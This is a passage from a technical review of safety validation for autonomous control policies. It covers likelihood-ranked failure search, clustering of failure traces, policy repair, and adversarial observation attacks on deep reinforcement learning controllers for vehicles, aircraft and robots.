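| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

The two smaller penalties produced more likely failures, as one would expect if a very large penalty obscures differences in likelihood during training. But the trend is uneven, and the study gives one result per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In this sweep, each meter of clearance also added 1,000 to the fixed penalty, so passing the other vehicle at 3 m gave a total penalty of 3,500 with the smallest $\alpha$ and 4,000 with the next smallest.

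The main experiments used a penalty of 5,000, although 1,000 had produced more likely failures. Other settings mattered as much. The best average score in the sweep was −1,186, better than DiFS's, but it came from a learning rate at which only 3 percent of episodes collided. AST's scores therefore depend heavily on the solver's tuning. In this study, AST found collisions with very little computation, but there is no good reason to call them the most likely ones.

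### Aligning and reducing the traces

Episodes end at different times, so the tester first has to align the traces by counting steps back from the impact. Suppose the same burst of errors causes a crash ten steps later in two episodes, at step 60 in one and step 80 in the other. If the tester counted from the start of each episode, the bursts would fall at steps 50 and 70 and look like two patterns instead of one.

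Failure traces can differ in length, and studies handle this in different ways. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pads shorter traces with zeros until all have the same length, so length itself can affect how the traces are grouped. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compares only the last eight steps before a collision when removing duplicates. This lines up the impacts but discards any earlier cause, such as a drift that began 30 steps before. Both studies test policies trained by deep RL, but their traces record how the vehicle or robot moved rather than observation errors. Warner and colleagues index their error traces by time step and describe no adjustment for length.

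The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes long traces with a few numbers. Put the traces in a table $D$, with one row per failure and one column per time step, and subtract the average trace $\mu$ from every row. PCA finds the pattern over time along which the rows differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on:

$$D - \mathbf{1}\mu^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad D^{*} = (D-\mathbf{1}\mu^{\top})\,V_k, \qquad \hat D = D^{*}V_k^{\top} + \mathbf{1}\mu^{\top}.$$

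Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The columns of $V$ are the patterns, or principal components, and $V_k$ keeps the first $k$ of them. Each row of $D^{*}$ holds one trace's scores, which measure how much of each pattern the trace contains. The last formula rebuilds an approximate trace from its scores. The squared diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are proportional to the share of the total variance that each component explains.

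In the toy lander, the first component of the failures is the growing run of errors that pushes the craft sideways. Its score is positive for failures on one side of the pad and negative for those on the other. This pattern completely determines whether the landing fails, but it explains only 46 percent of the variance because the other nine directions still contain ordinary noise. In a landing of 100 steps, it would explain about 7 percent and still completely determine whether the landing fails.

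Warner and colleagues applied PCA to 300 failures from their trained AST agent. The sideways errors followed a consistent pattern. The lengthwise errors varied more, and the first three components explained only 40 percent of their variance. Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise errors have more influence on whether the cut-in succeeds.

That may be right, but the variance doesn't establish it. PCA first subtracts the average trace, so an error that is the same in every failure adds nothing to the variance, even if no crash can happen without it. Lengthwise errors could also vary widely because they made little difference. Warner and colleagues say elsewhere that a leftward bias, which is a sideways error, is necessary for the collision. Replaying the traces with only the lengthwise or only the sideways errors would show which kind matters more.

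The same caution applies to timing. The largest entries in the components came just before impact. Strictly, these entries show only when the failures differed most from one another. Warner and colleagues take them to mark the moments when the truck was most sensitive to errors, which is plausible. Removing the errors at those steps and rerunning the simulation would test this directly. Because the traces came from AST, the components reflect which failures the solver tends to find as well as the planner's weaknesses.

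### Grouping the failures

Warner and colleagues grouped the scores with k-means and reported three clusters. The algorithm assigns each trace to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The tester chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm returns that many whether or not the failures have that many causes. Xu and colleagues warn that a single choice of $k$ can bias a comparison between search methods, so they repeat their comparison for every value from 2 to 40.

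Humeniuk and colleagues group failures by events instead of by numerical traces. They translate each collision into a sequence such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes, then collision", and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. An algorithm then finds groups of closely linked sequences. For each of two driving policies trained by deep Q-learning, this reduced roughly 200 failures to about 12 patterns. They tuned the method on about 100 scenarios that people had sorted into seven groups, so its groups partly reflect those people's judgment.

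A cluster also needs a description that an engineer can use. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) grouped near mid-air collisions from the ACAS X simulations using decision trees that branch on logical statements about what happens over time. Each cluster came with a readable explanation. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to explain and group failures. It cautions that no single grouping is the correct one and that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

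### Rebuilding a typical trace and replaying it

The center of a cluster is a set of average scores, which the PCA formula turns back into an error sequence. Warner and colleagues call this sequence an "eigenfailure". In the toy lander, averaging all the rightward failures gives a sequence that also fails, leaving the craft 0.91 m off center. This sequence is about 4.5 nats more likely than a typical member of its cluster, because the ordinary noise averages out. Averaging the leftward and rightward failures together gives a sequence close to zero, and the craft lands safely, so the tester has to cluster the failures before averaging them. With a neural network, even the average of a tight cluster might not fail, so the tester has to replay it to check.

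Warner and colleagues report that their rebuilt traces caused collisions in every scenario they tried, both the original and similar ones. In a separate test, they moved the cut-in distance by 5 m in each direction and got 100 collisions in 100 episodes both times. But that test reran the trained AST agent, which can choose new errors as the situation changes, so it doesn't show that a fixed error sequence would also cause collisions in nearby scenarios. A useful control would replay equally unlikely sequences of a different shape. If those also crashed the truck, the particular pattern would not explain the collisions.

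The rebuilt traces also showed a rightward bias before the collision that was not necessary for the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute this bias to AST maximizing log-probability and reward. However, the noise model has zero mean, so an unnecessary error lowers the log-probability. Incomplete training seems a better explanation, unless the rightward error made the crash happen sooner and so avoided the penalty for further steps.

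Humeniuk and colleagues find more failures by recording the other car's actions in a collision and replaying them from different starting positions, lanes and speeds while the tested policy responds as usual. With the same total budget, this found about 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. Their algorithm searches for starting conditions that lead to a collision, so the result doesn't show how often the same actions would cause one from a randomly chosen start.

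A replay must also use the final policy. Xu and colleagues used it to rerun episodes recorded during training. In a parking task, 71 recorded failures became passes, more than half of the failures they reran, while 20 passes became failures. In a simulated humanoid task, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. A tester who clustered the original failures would have spent much of the effort on problems the final policy no longer had.

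### Was the crash avoidable?

Warner and colleagues used two measures from traffic engineering to separate planner failures from unavoidable crashes. For a vehicle closing on the one ahead at speed $\Delta v$ across a gap $g$, the usual forms are

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{g}{\Delta v}, \qquad \text{required deceleration} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2g}.$$

Nine of the 300 DiFS episodes ended in a collision, and ten others were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Applying the second measure with a limit of 7 meters per second squared classifies four of the collisions as unavoidable and five as planner failures.

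This split depends on the time of measurement. If the truck keeps closing at 10 m/s, the required deceleration is 3.3 m/s² at a gap of 15 m, 5 m/s² at 10 m and 7.1 m/s² at 7 m. It grows without bound as the gap shrinks, so a crash that gentle braking could have prevented earlier becomes "unavoidable" shortly before impact. In the trucking study, the required deceleration passed its limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, while the time to collision passed its limit 2.24 seconds before. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented some of the four crashes classed as unavoidable.

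Humeniuk and colleagues make the judgment earlier, when the other vehicle begins its maneuver. If both vehicles are in the same lane and can brake at 5 meters per second squared, their rule for a safe gap, in meters, is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{10} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles in meters per second. Two vehicles traveling at 25 need a gap of 10 m. A follower at 29 behind a leader at 20 needs 55 m. If the other vehicle cuts in or brakes with less than this gap, the collision does not count against the policy. For observation noise, a tester could similarly ask whether the true gap was still safe when the harmful errors began.

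Which driver is at fault depends on the constants in the formula. The 0.2 is a reaction time in seconds, and raising it to one second would triple the safe gap for the two vehicles at 25 m/s, from 10 m to 30 m. More crashes would then count as the other driver's fault. Corso and colleagues similarly warn that the parameters of their own blame rule affect which failures AST discovers.

### Repairing the policy and testing it again

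In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues reported the failures to the development team to inform design and risk assessment. Warner and colleagues diagnose failures but report no change to the planner. Other researchers have used sampled failures to repair a controller automatically, but the repair may not work on failures that were not used to make it.

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) alternates between sampling failures, weighted by likelihood and severity, and adjusting the policy to avoid them while keeping it close to the original. It alternates because each repair changes which failures are likely, so a policy that avoids all the earlier failures may still be vulnerable to others. The disturbances are uncertain features of the environment, such as the behavior of other cars, not observation errors.

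They tested one repair on a small race car that steers using a depth camera. Its controller combined conventional components with a neural network and was not trained by reinforcement learning. In 1,000 fresh simulations, the failure rate fell from 4.4 to 0.6 percent, which is clear evidence of improvement. In 20 trials on the real car, failures fell from five to one. If the repair had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this favorable about 9 percent of the time.

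A policy can also fail less often because it attempts less. In a separate simulated highway task, where the car had to overtake two others, Dawson and colleagues started from policies trained by PPO. In the example they show, the repaired policy was safer because it no longer made the risky overtaking maneuver. A test of a repair should therefore measure whether the policy still completes its task.

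The choice of failures also affects how much retraining helps. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies* (2021) retrained deep RL driving policies alongside an adversarial car. Retraining reduced the policies' collisions when the adversary was rewarded for making them steer off the road, but did not help much when the adversary was rewarded for causing collisions.

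Reusing an agent trained against an old controller can make a new controller look safer than it is. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, a trained AST agent caused the tested ship to collide in 68 percent of episodes. Against a modified collision-avoidance system, the same agent succeeded in only 19 percent, but after another ten million steps of training it succeeded in 55 percent. Most of the apparent improvement came from testing the modified system with an agent trained on the original. The agent controlled other ships instead of adding observation errors, but one that adds errors could become outdated in the same way.

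*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, the follow-up to the intersection study, uses sampled observation errors while the car is driving. Its planner uses a faster version of the diffusion model, which generates 1,000 error sequences in 0.28 seconds instead of 25 seconds. At each step before the intersection, the planner generates 200 sequences, simulates them and keeps the 40 most dangerous. It then chooses a path that stays as far as possible from where the other car would be in those 40 simulations.

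In 130,000 fresh simulations each, the new planner had 11 collisions and the Intelligent Driver Model had 29, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The planner was no slower, but both controllers failed to reach the destination within the time limit in about 86 percent of episodes. Judging by the earlier Monte Carlo rates, most of the collisions probably involved a car from the north. For that road, the faster model covered only 20 percent of the true failures, compared with 90 percent for the original. The sampled failures also came from simulations that assumed the Intelligent Driver Model was driving. Finding the new planner's weaknesses would require training a new failure sampler against it.

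## Which failure patterns have been found in deep RL policies?

No known published study disturbs the observations of a deep RL policy and ranks the resulting failures by likelihood. Current knowledge about such policies comes from studies that lack at least one of these features. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a deep RL system that keeps aircraft apart, but they disturbed the surrounding traffic rather than the system's sensors. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and Tsourdos (2024) compared deep RL navigation policies under simulated partial or total loss of sensor data (sensor denial), but did not rank failures by likelihood. The table sorts these and the closest earlier studies.

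| Study | System under test | Trained by deep RL? | Observations disturbed? | Likelihood scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delecki and colleagues, 2023 | Pendulum | Yes (PPO) | No (torque) | Yes |
| Delecki and colleagues, 2023 | Lander | No (network copied from a table) | Yes | Yes |
| Delecki and colleagues, 2024 (DiFS) | Lander, F-16, car | No | Yes | Only through the first batch |
| Koren and colleagues | Car at a crosswalk | No | Yes, along with pedestrians | Yes |
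| Julian and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | No (supervised learning) | Yes | Yes, by size limit |
| Warner and colleagues | Truck planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uesato and colleagues | Driving, humanoid | Yes | No (starting conditions) | In the risk estimate |
| Guo and colleagues | Aircraft separation | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Parking, humanoid, driving | Yes | No (starting conditions) | No |
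| Du and Driggs-Campbell | Highway driving | Yes | No (other cars) | No |
| *CORE-RL* | Robot navigation | Yes | Yes | No (random draws) |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Navigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Driving, navigation | Yes | Yes | No |

"Reinforcement learning" in a title often refers to the method used to search for failures, not to the system being tested. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a NASA paper, tests a prototype of ACAS sXu. "RL" also describes the search in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of NASA slides by Lipkis and Agogino (2023), and in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025). Neither title indicates how the tested system was developed.

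### A pendulum that falls more easily to one side

The clearest likelihood-ranked failure pattern in a deep RL policy comes from a 2023 pendulum experiment by Delecki and colleagues. They used PPO to train a small network, with two layers of 32 units, for a million time steps. The network takes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity as input and applies a torque of up to 2 newton-meters to keep it upright. Their search added a random torque at each of 50 steps, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 newton-meters (a variance of 0.1). An episode failed when the pendulum leaned more than 0.5 radians (29 degrees), beyond which the motor can't overcome gravity.

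Researchers sampled failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log-density to make large moves between plausible failures. A hard requirement that the episode fail gives no gradient for safe episodes, so the method replaces it with a smooth penalty on the distance to failure. They compared this sampler with two black-box methods: plain Monte Carlo and Particle Gibbs, which repeatedly resamples a population of 1,000 candidate trajectories.

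Coverage here differs from the measure in the DiFS study. Delecki and colleagues laid a grid over the space of disturbance trajectories and measured the distance $d_j$ from each of the $n$ grid points to the nearest sampled failure, capped at the grid spacing $g$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\,g)}{g}.$$

A value of 1 means a failure on every grid point, and 0 means none within one grid spacing of any point.

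| System | Sampler | Samples that fail | Mean log-likelihood | Highest log-likelihood | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (PPO) | Hamiltonian | 98% | −24.7 | −8.2 | 0.75 |
| Pendulum (PPO) | Monte Carlo | 0.3% | −18.4 | −13.8 | 0.024 |
| Pendulum (PPO) | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | −21.4 | −19.9 | 0.0002 |
| Lander (copied network) | Hamiltonian | 16% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Lander (copied network) | Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.00002 |
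| Lander (copied network) | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.003 |
| Crosswalk (hand-written) | Hamiltonian | 78% | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Crosswalk (hand-written) | Monte Carlo | 0.05% | −12.1 | −12.4 | near 0 |
| Crosswalk (hand-written) | Particle Gibbs | 17% | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The gradient-based sampler found the most likely single failure in all three problems. It also covered more of the grid, partly because it produced more failures. Out of 10,000 pendulum samples per method, it produced about 9,800 failures, while Monte Carlo produced 30 and Particle Gibbs produced two. One entry in the crosswalk rows must be a misprint, because the highest Monte Carlo score is below the mean.

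Pendulum falls in the negative direction had a higher mean log-likelihood (−17.4) than falls in the positive direction (−28.1). The most likely failure that each of the three samplers found was also in the negative direction. Negative falls were more direct, whereas the pendulum hesitated before some positive falls. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this controller may resist disturbances better on the positive side.

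The gap of 10.7 nats is a difference in log-density, so it doesn't mean that the pendulum falls to the negative side $e^{10.7}$ (about 44,000) times as often. Episode length may explain some of the gap. If the score sums log-densities until the fall, each extra step of ordinary noise lowers it by 0.27 nats on average, so a fall that takes a second longer scores about 2.7 nats lower for that reason alone.

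The sampled failures are better evidence that both kinds of fall exist than of how common each one is. Their overall mean of −24.7 implies that about two thirds of them were positive. The 30 random failures follow the true failure distribution, and their mean of −18.4 implies that only about one in ten were positive. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same average score in each direction for both samplers. The shares probably differ because the method ran ten separate chains of samples. A chain that starts among falls to one side may never cross to the other, so the split depends partly on where the chains began.

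The torque limit, the noise and gravity are the same on both sides, so the asymmetry must come from the network unless the pendulum started off-center. A tester could check this by reversing the signs of the policy's inputs and output. If the weak side then switches, the asymmetry comes from the network.

It is unknown whether the same weakness would appear under observation noise. When a torque moves the pendulum, the network receives the pendulum's true position and can correct it. But a false reading makes the network itself push the pendulum away from upright, so the outcome depends on how the network responds to states the pendulum isn't in.

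### A lander with noisy readings and a copied policy

Unlike the pendulum, the lander in the same paper has noisy observations, and the noise in its height reading has a standard deviation of 1 m. The lander's network copies a table of actions, which Delecki and colleagues computed by solving a simplified version of the task with a grid of states that the planner could observe exactly.

The failures formed several isolated groups. The experimenters ran 30 chains to reach them and used a separate black-box optimizer to find a promising starting point for each chain.

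The most likely crash resulted from badly timed errors in the height reading, but the underlying fault could lie in the table, in errors made when copying it, or in the Kalman filter. Running the original table with the same filter and noise would show whether the copying matters. There is some reason to suspect the table, because its planner assumed exact observations and so had no incentive to brake early in case the height reading was wrong. A PPO policy trained on exact states would also lack that incentive, so it could plausibly fail in the same way. A policy trained with noisy readings might learn to brake early.

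What looks like a weakness of the controller in a single search can depend on the noise settings, the score and the solver. In the crosswalk results, the most likely collisions involved little change in the pedestrian's movement and relied on sensor noise that made the car misjudge the pedestrian's distance or speed. In the similar crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, the deep RL solver used very little sensor noise and mostly changed the pedestrian's movement, even though both studies tested hand-written driving models of the same family.

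### Aircraft that rely on one another

Guo and colleagues tested a deep RL policy in simulated air traffic. Two routes cross in one sector, and the 30 aircraft that enter during each episode cannot leave their routes. Every 12 seconds, the policy advises each aircraft it controls to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate.

A PPO solver controlled one, two or five of the aircraft and tried to bring them close to others. Its reward at each step was 1 if the nearest aircraft was within 3 nautical miles, between 0 and 1 from 3 to 10 nautical miles, and 0 beyond that. The reward did not depend on how likely a maneuver was. The main measure was the average number of aircraft per episode that came into conflict with another.

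| Aircraft under solver control | Solver: aircraft in conflict | Random speed changes: aircraft in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

When the solver controlled one aircraft, conflicts between that aircraft and those following the policy accounted for 1.84 of its 2.02 conflicts per episode. If each conflict counts both aircraft, and the solver's aircraft leaves the test after its first conflict, that aircraft had a conflict in about 92 percent of episodes, compared with about 52 percent for an aircraft that changed speed at random. Random sampling easily finds failures this common, and with five aircraft the solver had almost no advantage.

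Another test simulated communication loss by having the affected aircraft hold their speed instead of running the policy on missing data. The aircraft that followed the policy still received the exact state of all surrounding aircraft, so the test disturbed the traffic but not the policy's observations.

It reports that when one aircraft held its speed and the solver controlled one or two others, conflicts between the steady aircraft and those following the policy involved about one aircraft per episode on average. By the same counting, this means a conflict in roughly half of the episodes. Holding speed is about the most ordinary thing an aircraft can do, so a search that scored likelihood would probably have ranked these failures first. The policy may have learned to rely on other aircraft giving way, because it trained among aircraft that all adjusted to one another. It is also possible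 that speed changes alone can't always resolve a conflict at a crossing. Testing a conventional controller in the same traffic would help to decide between these explanations.

Guo and colleagues also report that having more aircraft without communication did not clearly lead to more conflicts among the aircraft following the policy. They take this as a sign that the policy still keeps those aircraft apart to some degree. The comparison is hard to interpret because each aircraft without communication replaces one that follows the policy, which leaves fewer pairs that could conflict. With one aircraft under solver control, raising the number without communication from one to ten cuts the number of policy-following pairs from 378 to 171.

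The remaining settings changed the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds. The policy controlled all 30 aircraft in these tests, so uncooperative pilots could not have caused the conflicts. A search over the minimum speed alone found a setting with 1.60 aircraft in conflict per episode, compared with 1.00 for random settings. A search over both limits reached 5.40, compared with 2.60. These limits restrict the policy's actions without corrupting its observations. The normal range is 156 to 346 knots, while the narrowest available range was 280 to 300. With a range that narrow, some of the conflicts may have been unavoidable for any controller that changes only speed.

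### Rare failures from ordinary starting conditions

Uesato and colleagues searched over starting conditions and did not perturb the observations. In the driving task, where a policy fails if its simulated car hits a wall, they searched over track shapes. In the humanoid task, they searched over starting poses.

The method learns from the failures of weaker policies during training. For each training episode, it records the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration, and whether the episode failed. It then trains a network, the failure predictor, to estimate the chance of failure from the first three. To test the finished policy, the search draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the policy from the one the predictor rates most likely to fail, and repeats until an episode fails.

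| Task | Episodes to the first failure, with predictor | Episodes to the first failure, at random |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |

The figures are expected numbers of episodes, given as the median across five separate agents, followed by the lowest and highest values. Every candidate comes from the environment's usual distribution of starting conditions, so the search can't return a start that the environment would never produce. The search doesn't rank the failures it finds by probability density.

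Likelihood does enter their estimate of the failure rate, which uses importance sampling. Even with a fixed start, an episode can succeed or fail by chance, because the policy and the simulator have randomness that the tester doesn't control. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from start $x$. The variance of the estimate then depends on $\int p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)\,dx$, which is smallest for

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

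If two starts have the same density, but one always fails and the other fails in 1 percent of episodes, the second should be sampled a tenth as often as the first, rather than a hundredth. If the start fully determines the outcome, $f$ is either 0 or 1, and the formula gives the failure distribution from the section on sampling. A tester who adds observation noise to a stochastic policy could use the same square root, because the noise does not fully determine the outcome.

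With this proposal, the humanoid estimate needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the reference rate 95 percent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the two methods needed 750 and 11,000 episodes. A factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimator that missed half the failures would still meet it.

The method assumes that early policies fail in ways related to the final one, and its success is indirect evidence that they do, at least for these tasks. Uesato and colleagues also reran the exact starts that had caused failures in training, most recent first. This worked much less well, needing about 10,000 episodes to find a humanoid failure in the median case. For one humanoid policy, none of the old failures recurred. Training evidently taught the policies to handle many of these starts, but they could still fail from similar ones.

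*DreamTest*, by Xu and colleagues, also searches over starting configurations and supports the same conclusion. Its predictor learns from the training log how whole episodes unfold, then generates new ones. In 50 proposed parking tests, the best version found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 for random tests. In a driving task called DonkeyCar, when the experimenters reran configurations from the log with the final policy, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures. Yet the predictor ranked a failing configuration above a passing one 83 percent of the time, whether it was judged on the old outcomes or the new ones. The kinds of configuration that tend to cause failures stayed much the same.

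### Fixed amounts of sensor noise

Some studies add noise to the observations of deep RL policies at levels fixed in advance. *CORE-RL* tested policies on SafetyPointGoal, in which a small simulated robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. It gives results for pairs of noise levels, which appear to be action noise first and state noise second. If so, state noise was far more harmful than action noise. What appears to be the overall failure rate of a PPO policy rose from 10.6 percent without noise to 29.0 percent at a state-noise level of 0.05 and 45.8 percent at 0.10, but stayed between 10 and 11 percent at the same levels of action noise.

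The work also included tests of PPO-Lagrangian, a variant that adjusts a penalty during training to keep the policy within a safety limit. Without noise, its failure rate was lower than plain PPO's, at 7.8 percent, but it rose to 57.5 and 78.6 percent at the same levels of state noise. Most of the increase seems to have come from poor task performance, and a smaller part from breaking the safety limit. If so, PPO-Lagrangian looks fragile when failure includes not reaching the goal, but safer than plain PPO when only the safety limit counts.

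At failure rates like these, a tester doesn't need to search for failures, because the noise in the failing episodes is already a fair sample from the failure distribution. If the experimenters saved the random draws, they could easily calculate the noise's log-likelihood, and they could align and cluster the draws to see which errors matter. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether the robot failed because of persistent errors, one badly timed error or noise in a single sensor.

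Wisniewski and colleagues compared PPO with DreamerV3, a deep RL algorithm that learns a predictive model of its environment, and found that DreamerV3 outperformed the other methods. DreamerV3 may have done better because its internal model and memory let it use earlier observations when the current one is missing, which a policy that reacts only to its latest input can't do. Because algorithms can also differ in many other ways, a direct test of this explanation would compare policies that are identical except for memory.

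### Training method, training run or task?

An engineer who finds a weakness in a policy needs to know whether other controllers would share it. If it comes from the training method, other policies trained the same way will probably have it too. If it comes from one training run, retraining from a different random seed may remove it or move it elsewhere. If it comes from the task, replacing deep RL with another kind of controller won't help.

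The pendulum task is symmetric, so it is unlikely to explain why the controller is weaker on one side. But Delecki and colleagues report only one trained controller, so their result can't show whether the weakness comes from the training method or from that particular run. Nothing forces an ordinary network to treat left and right alike, so some asymmetry may be common, and which side is weaker could easily depend on the random seed. If either side were equally likely to be weaker in each run, five policies would all have the same weak side one time in 16, and ten policies one time in 512. A modest number of training runs would therefore reveal any consistent bias toward one side.

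Failure rates differ between agents trained on the same task. Among the five driving agents of Uesato and colleagues, the most reliable failed about once in 2,700 episodes and the least reliable once in 200. One agent's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to another's. The starting conditions that lead to failure seem to vary less between policies, since failure predictors trained on early policies also work on later ones. But those policies come from the same training run, so the similarity could be due to either the run or the task. Applying a predictor trained on one run to a policy from another would help separate these two explanations.

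Deep RL policies may be vulnerable to a steady bias, but this is only a conjecture. The toy lander illustrates the weakness, and the truck planner's collisions depended on a leftward bias, but neither is an RL policy. Much of this weakness may also be unrelated to learning. If the position reading is always 1 m off and the controller has no other information about position, it will steer toward a point 1 m from the pad's center, whether an engineer wrote it or PPO trained it. A policy that also receives camera images of the pad could detect the mismatch. The damage specific to deep RL is whatever exceeds the damage that the same readings cause with a good conventional controller.

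Badly timed errors delayed the F-16's pull-up and the lander's final thrust. Both tasks have a short period in which a late action can't be corrected. Any controller has to get through that period, so a PPO policy would probably be vulnerable there too. The size of the error it could tolerate may still depend on its training, but no published likelihood-ranked test is known to have measured this.

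## How does this differ from adversarial observation attacks?

Researchers know more about how deep RL policies respond to errors chosen by an opponent than to likely errors. Like a stress test, an adversarial observation attack adds an error at each step, but it picks the error that does the most damage within a fixed size limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave this work its formal basis, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

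An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an adversary $\nu$, a function that replaces the true state $s$ with another state from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy acts on the false state, while the environment continues from the true one. In most of the experiments the permitted set is a box,

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so no observed quantity may be off by more than $\epsilon$. With the policy frozen, the attacker's problem is

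$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to } \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every } s,$$

where $r_t$ is the policy's own reward. The damage is the objective and the size of the errors is the constraint. Most-likely failure analysis swaps them. It requires a certain amount of damage, the failure event, and then looks for the errors with the highest density.

Adversarial attacks and likelihood-weighted stress testing can find different failures even in the toy lander, which fails if it lands more than 0.8 m off-center after ten steps. An attacker limited to errors of 0.9 m per reading shifts every reading by 0.9 m to the same side, which is just enough to cause a failure. Under independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m, the log density of this error sequence is 4.1 nats below that of zero error. The most likely failure, whose errors grow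 from 0.20 m to 1.46 m, is 2.9 nats below, so its density is about three times as high. The attacker cannot produce this sequence because its last three errors exceed the limit.

| | Norm-bounded attack | Likelihood-weighted search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lowest total reward | Highest density under the noise model |
| Condition | Every error stays within the limit | The episode ends in the failure event |
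| What the tester supplies | A size limit | A noise model and a definition of failure |
| Access to the policy | Gradients for some attacks, inputs and outputs for others | Usually inputs and outputs only |
| What one success shows | Errors within the limit can do this much damage | A failure with this density exists |
| What a perfect search would show | No errors within the limit do more damage | No failing sequence has a higher density |

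Zhang and colleagues also explain why the usual model of noisy sensing, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), doesn't fit an attack. A POMDP uses a fixed probability for each observation in each state, which a noise model supplies, so it can't represent an adversary that picks the worst observation.

### The attacker as a learning agent

For a frozen policy, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

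$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The action depends on the false state $\hat s$, and the next state depends on the true state $s$. In a small problem, applying this formula repeatedly to a table of values gives the exact worst case, but a robot with continuous readings has too many states for a table.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second deep RL agent as the attacker. The attacker observes the true state, outputs an observation error, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. If the error falls outside the allowed bounds, the algorithm moves it to the nearest permitted value. The attacker needs no gradients from the policy because it treats the policy as part of its environment.

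This attack is close to adaptive stress testing (AST) without the likelihood term. An AST solver receives the log-density of each error as reward and is penalized if the episode ends safely, whereas the attacker is rewarded only for harm. A size limit acts like a noise model with uniform density inside the limit and zero density outside it, so all permitted failures of the same length get the same score.

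On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, an earlier attack stopped the robot and left it with less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned attacker made the robot walk in the wrong direction, which earned a large negative reward. The attack is strictly "optimal", as the paper's title puts it, only on the small problems. A neural network attacker may miss the worst case, just as an AST solver may miss the most likely failure.

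The same paper shows that neural networks aren't the only source of the weakness. In its grid world example, an agent with an exact table of the best actions reaches its goal easily, but an attacker who can only misreport the agent's position as a neighboring cell makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers earlier observations copes with the same attacker. This supports the suspicion that the lander's copied table could itself be at fault, and gives some support to the idea that memory protects a policy from bad readings.

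### What an attack costs in nats

Take a policy with 11 observed quantities, the number that *Admissable* (2026) lists for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Suppose the sensor noise is independent and Gaussian, and an attack pushes every quantity to two standard deviations at every step. The cost per step is half the sum of the squares:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 11 \times 2^2 = 22 \text{ nats}, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 11 \times 1 = 5.5 \text{ nats}$$

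for ordinary noise, whose squared errors average one. Over 100 steps the attack is 1,650 nats less likely than a typical draw. Its total squared size is 4,400, while ordinary episodes have about 1,100, give or take 47. No working sensor with this noise would ever produce it.

Much of that likelihood penalty may be unnecessary. An attacker is not penalized for pushing a quantity to its limit, so it has no reason to leave the unimportant ones alone. If only one of the 11 quantities matters, a tester could keep that push and replace the other ten with ordinary noise. The penalty would fall to 7 nats per step, and the gap over 100 steps would shrink from 1,650 nats to 150. To find out which pushes are necessary for the failure, a tester could replay the attack, returning one quantity at a time to ordinary noise.

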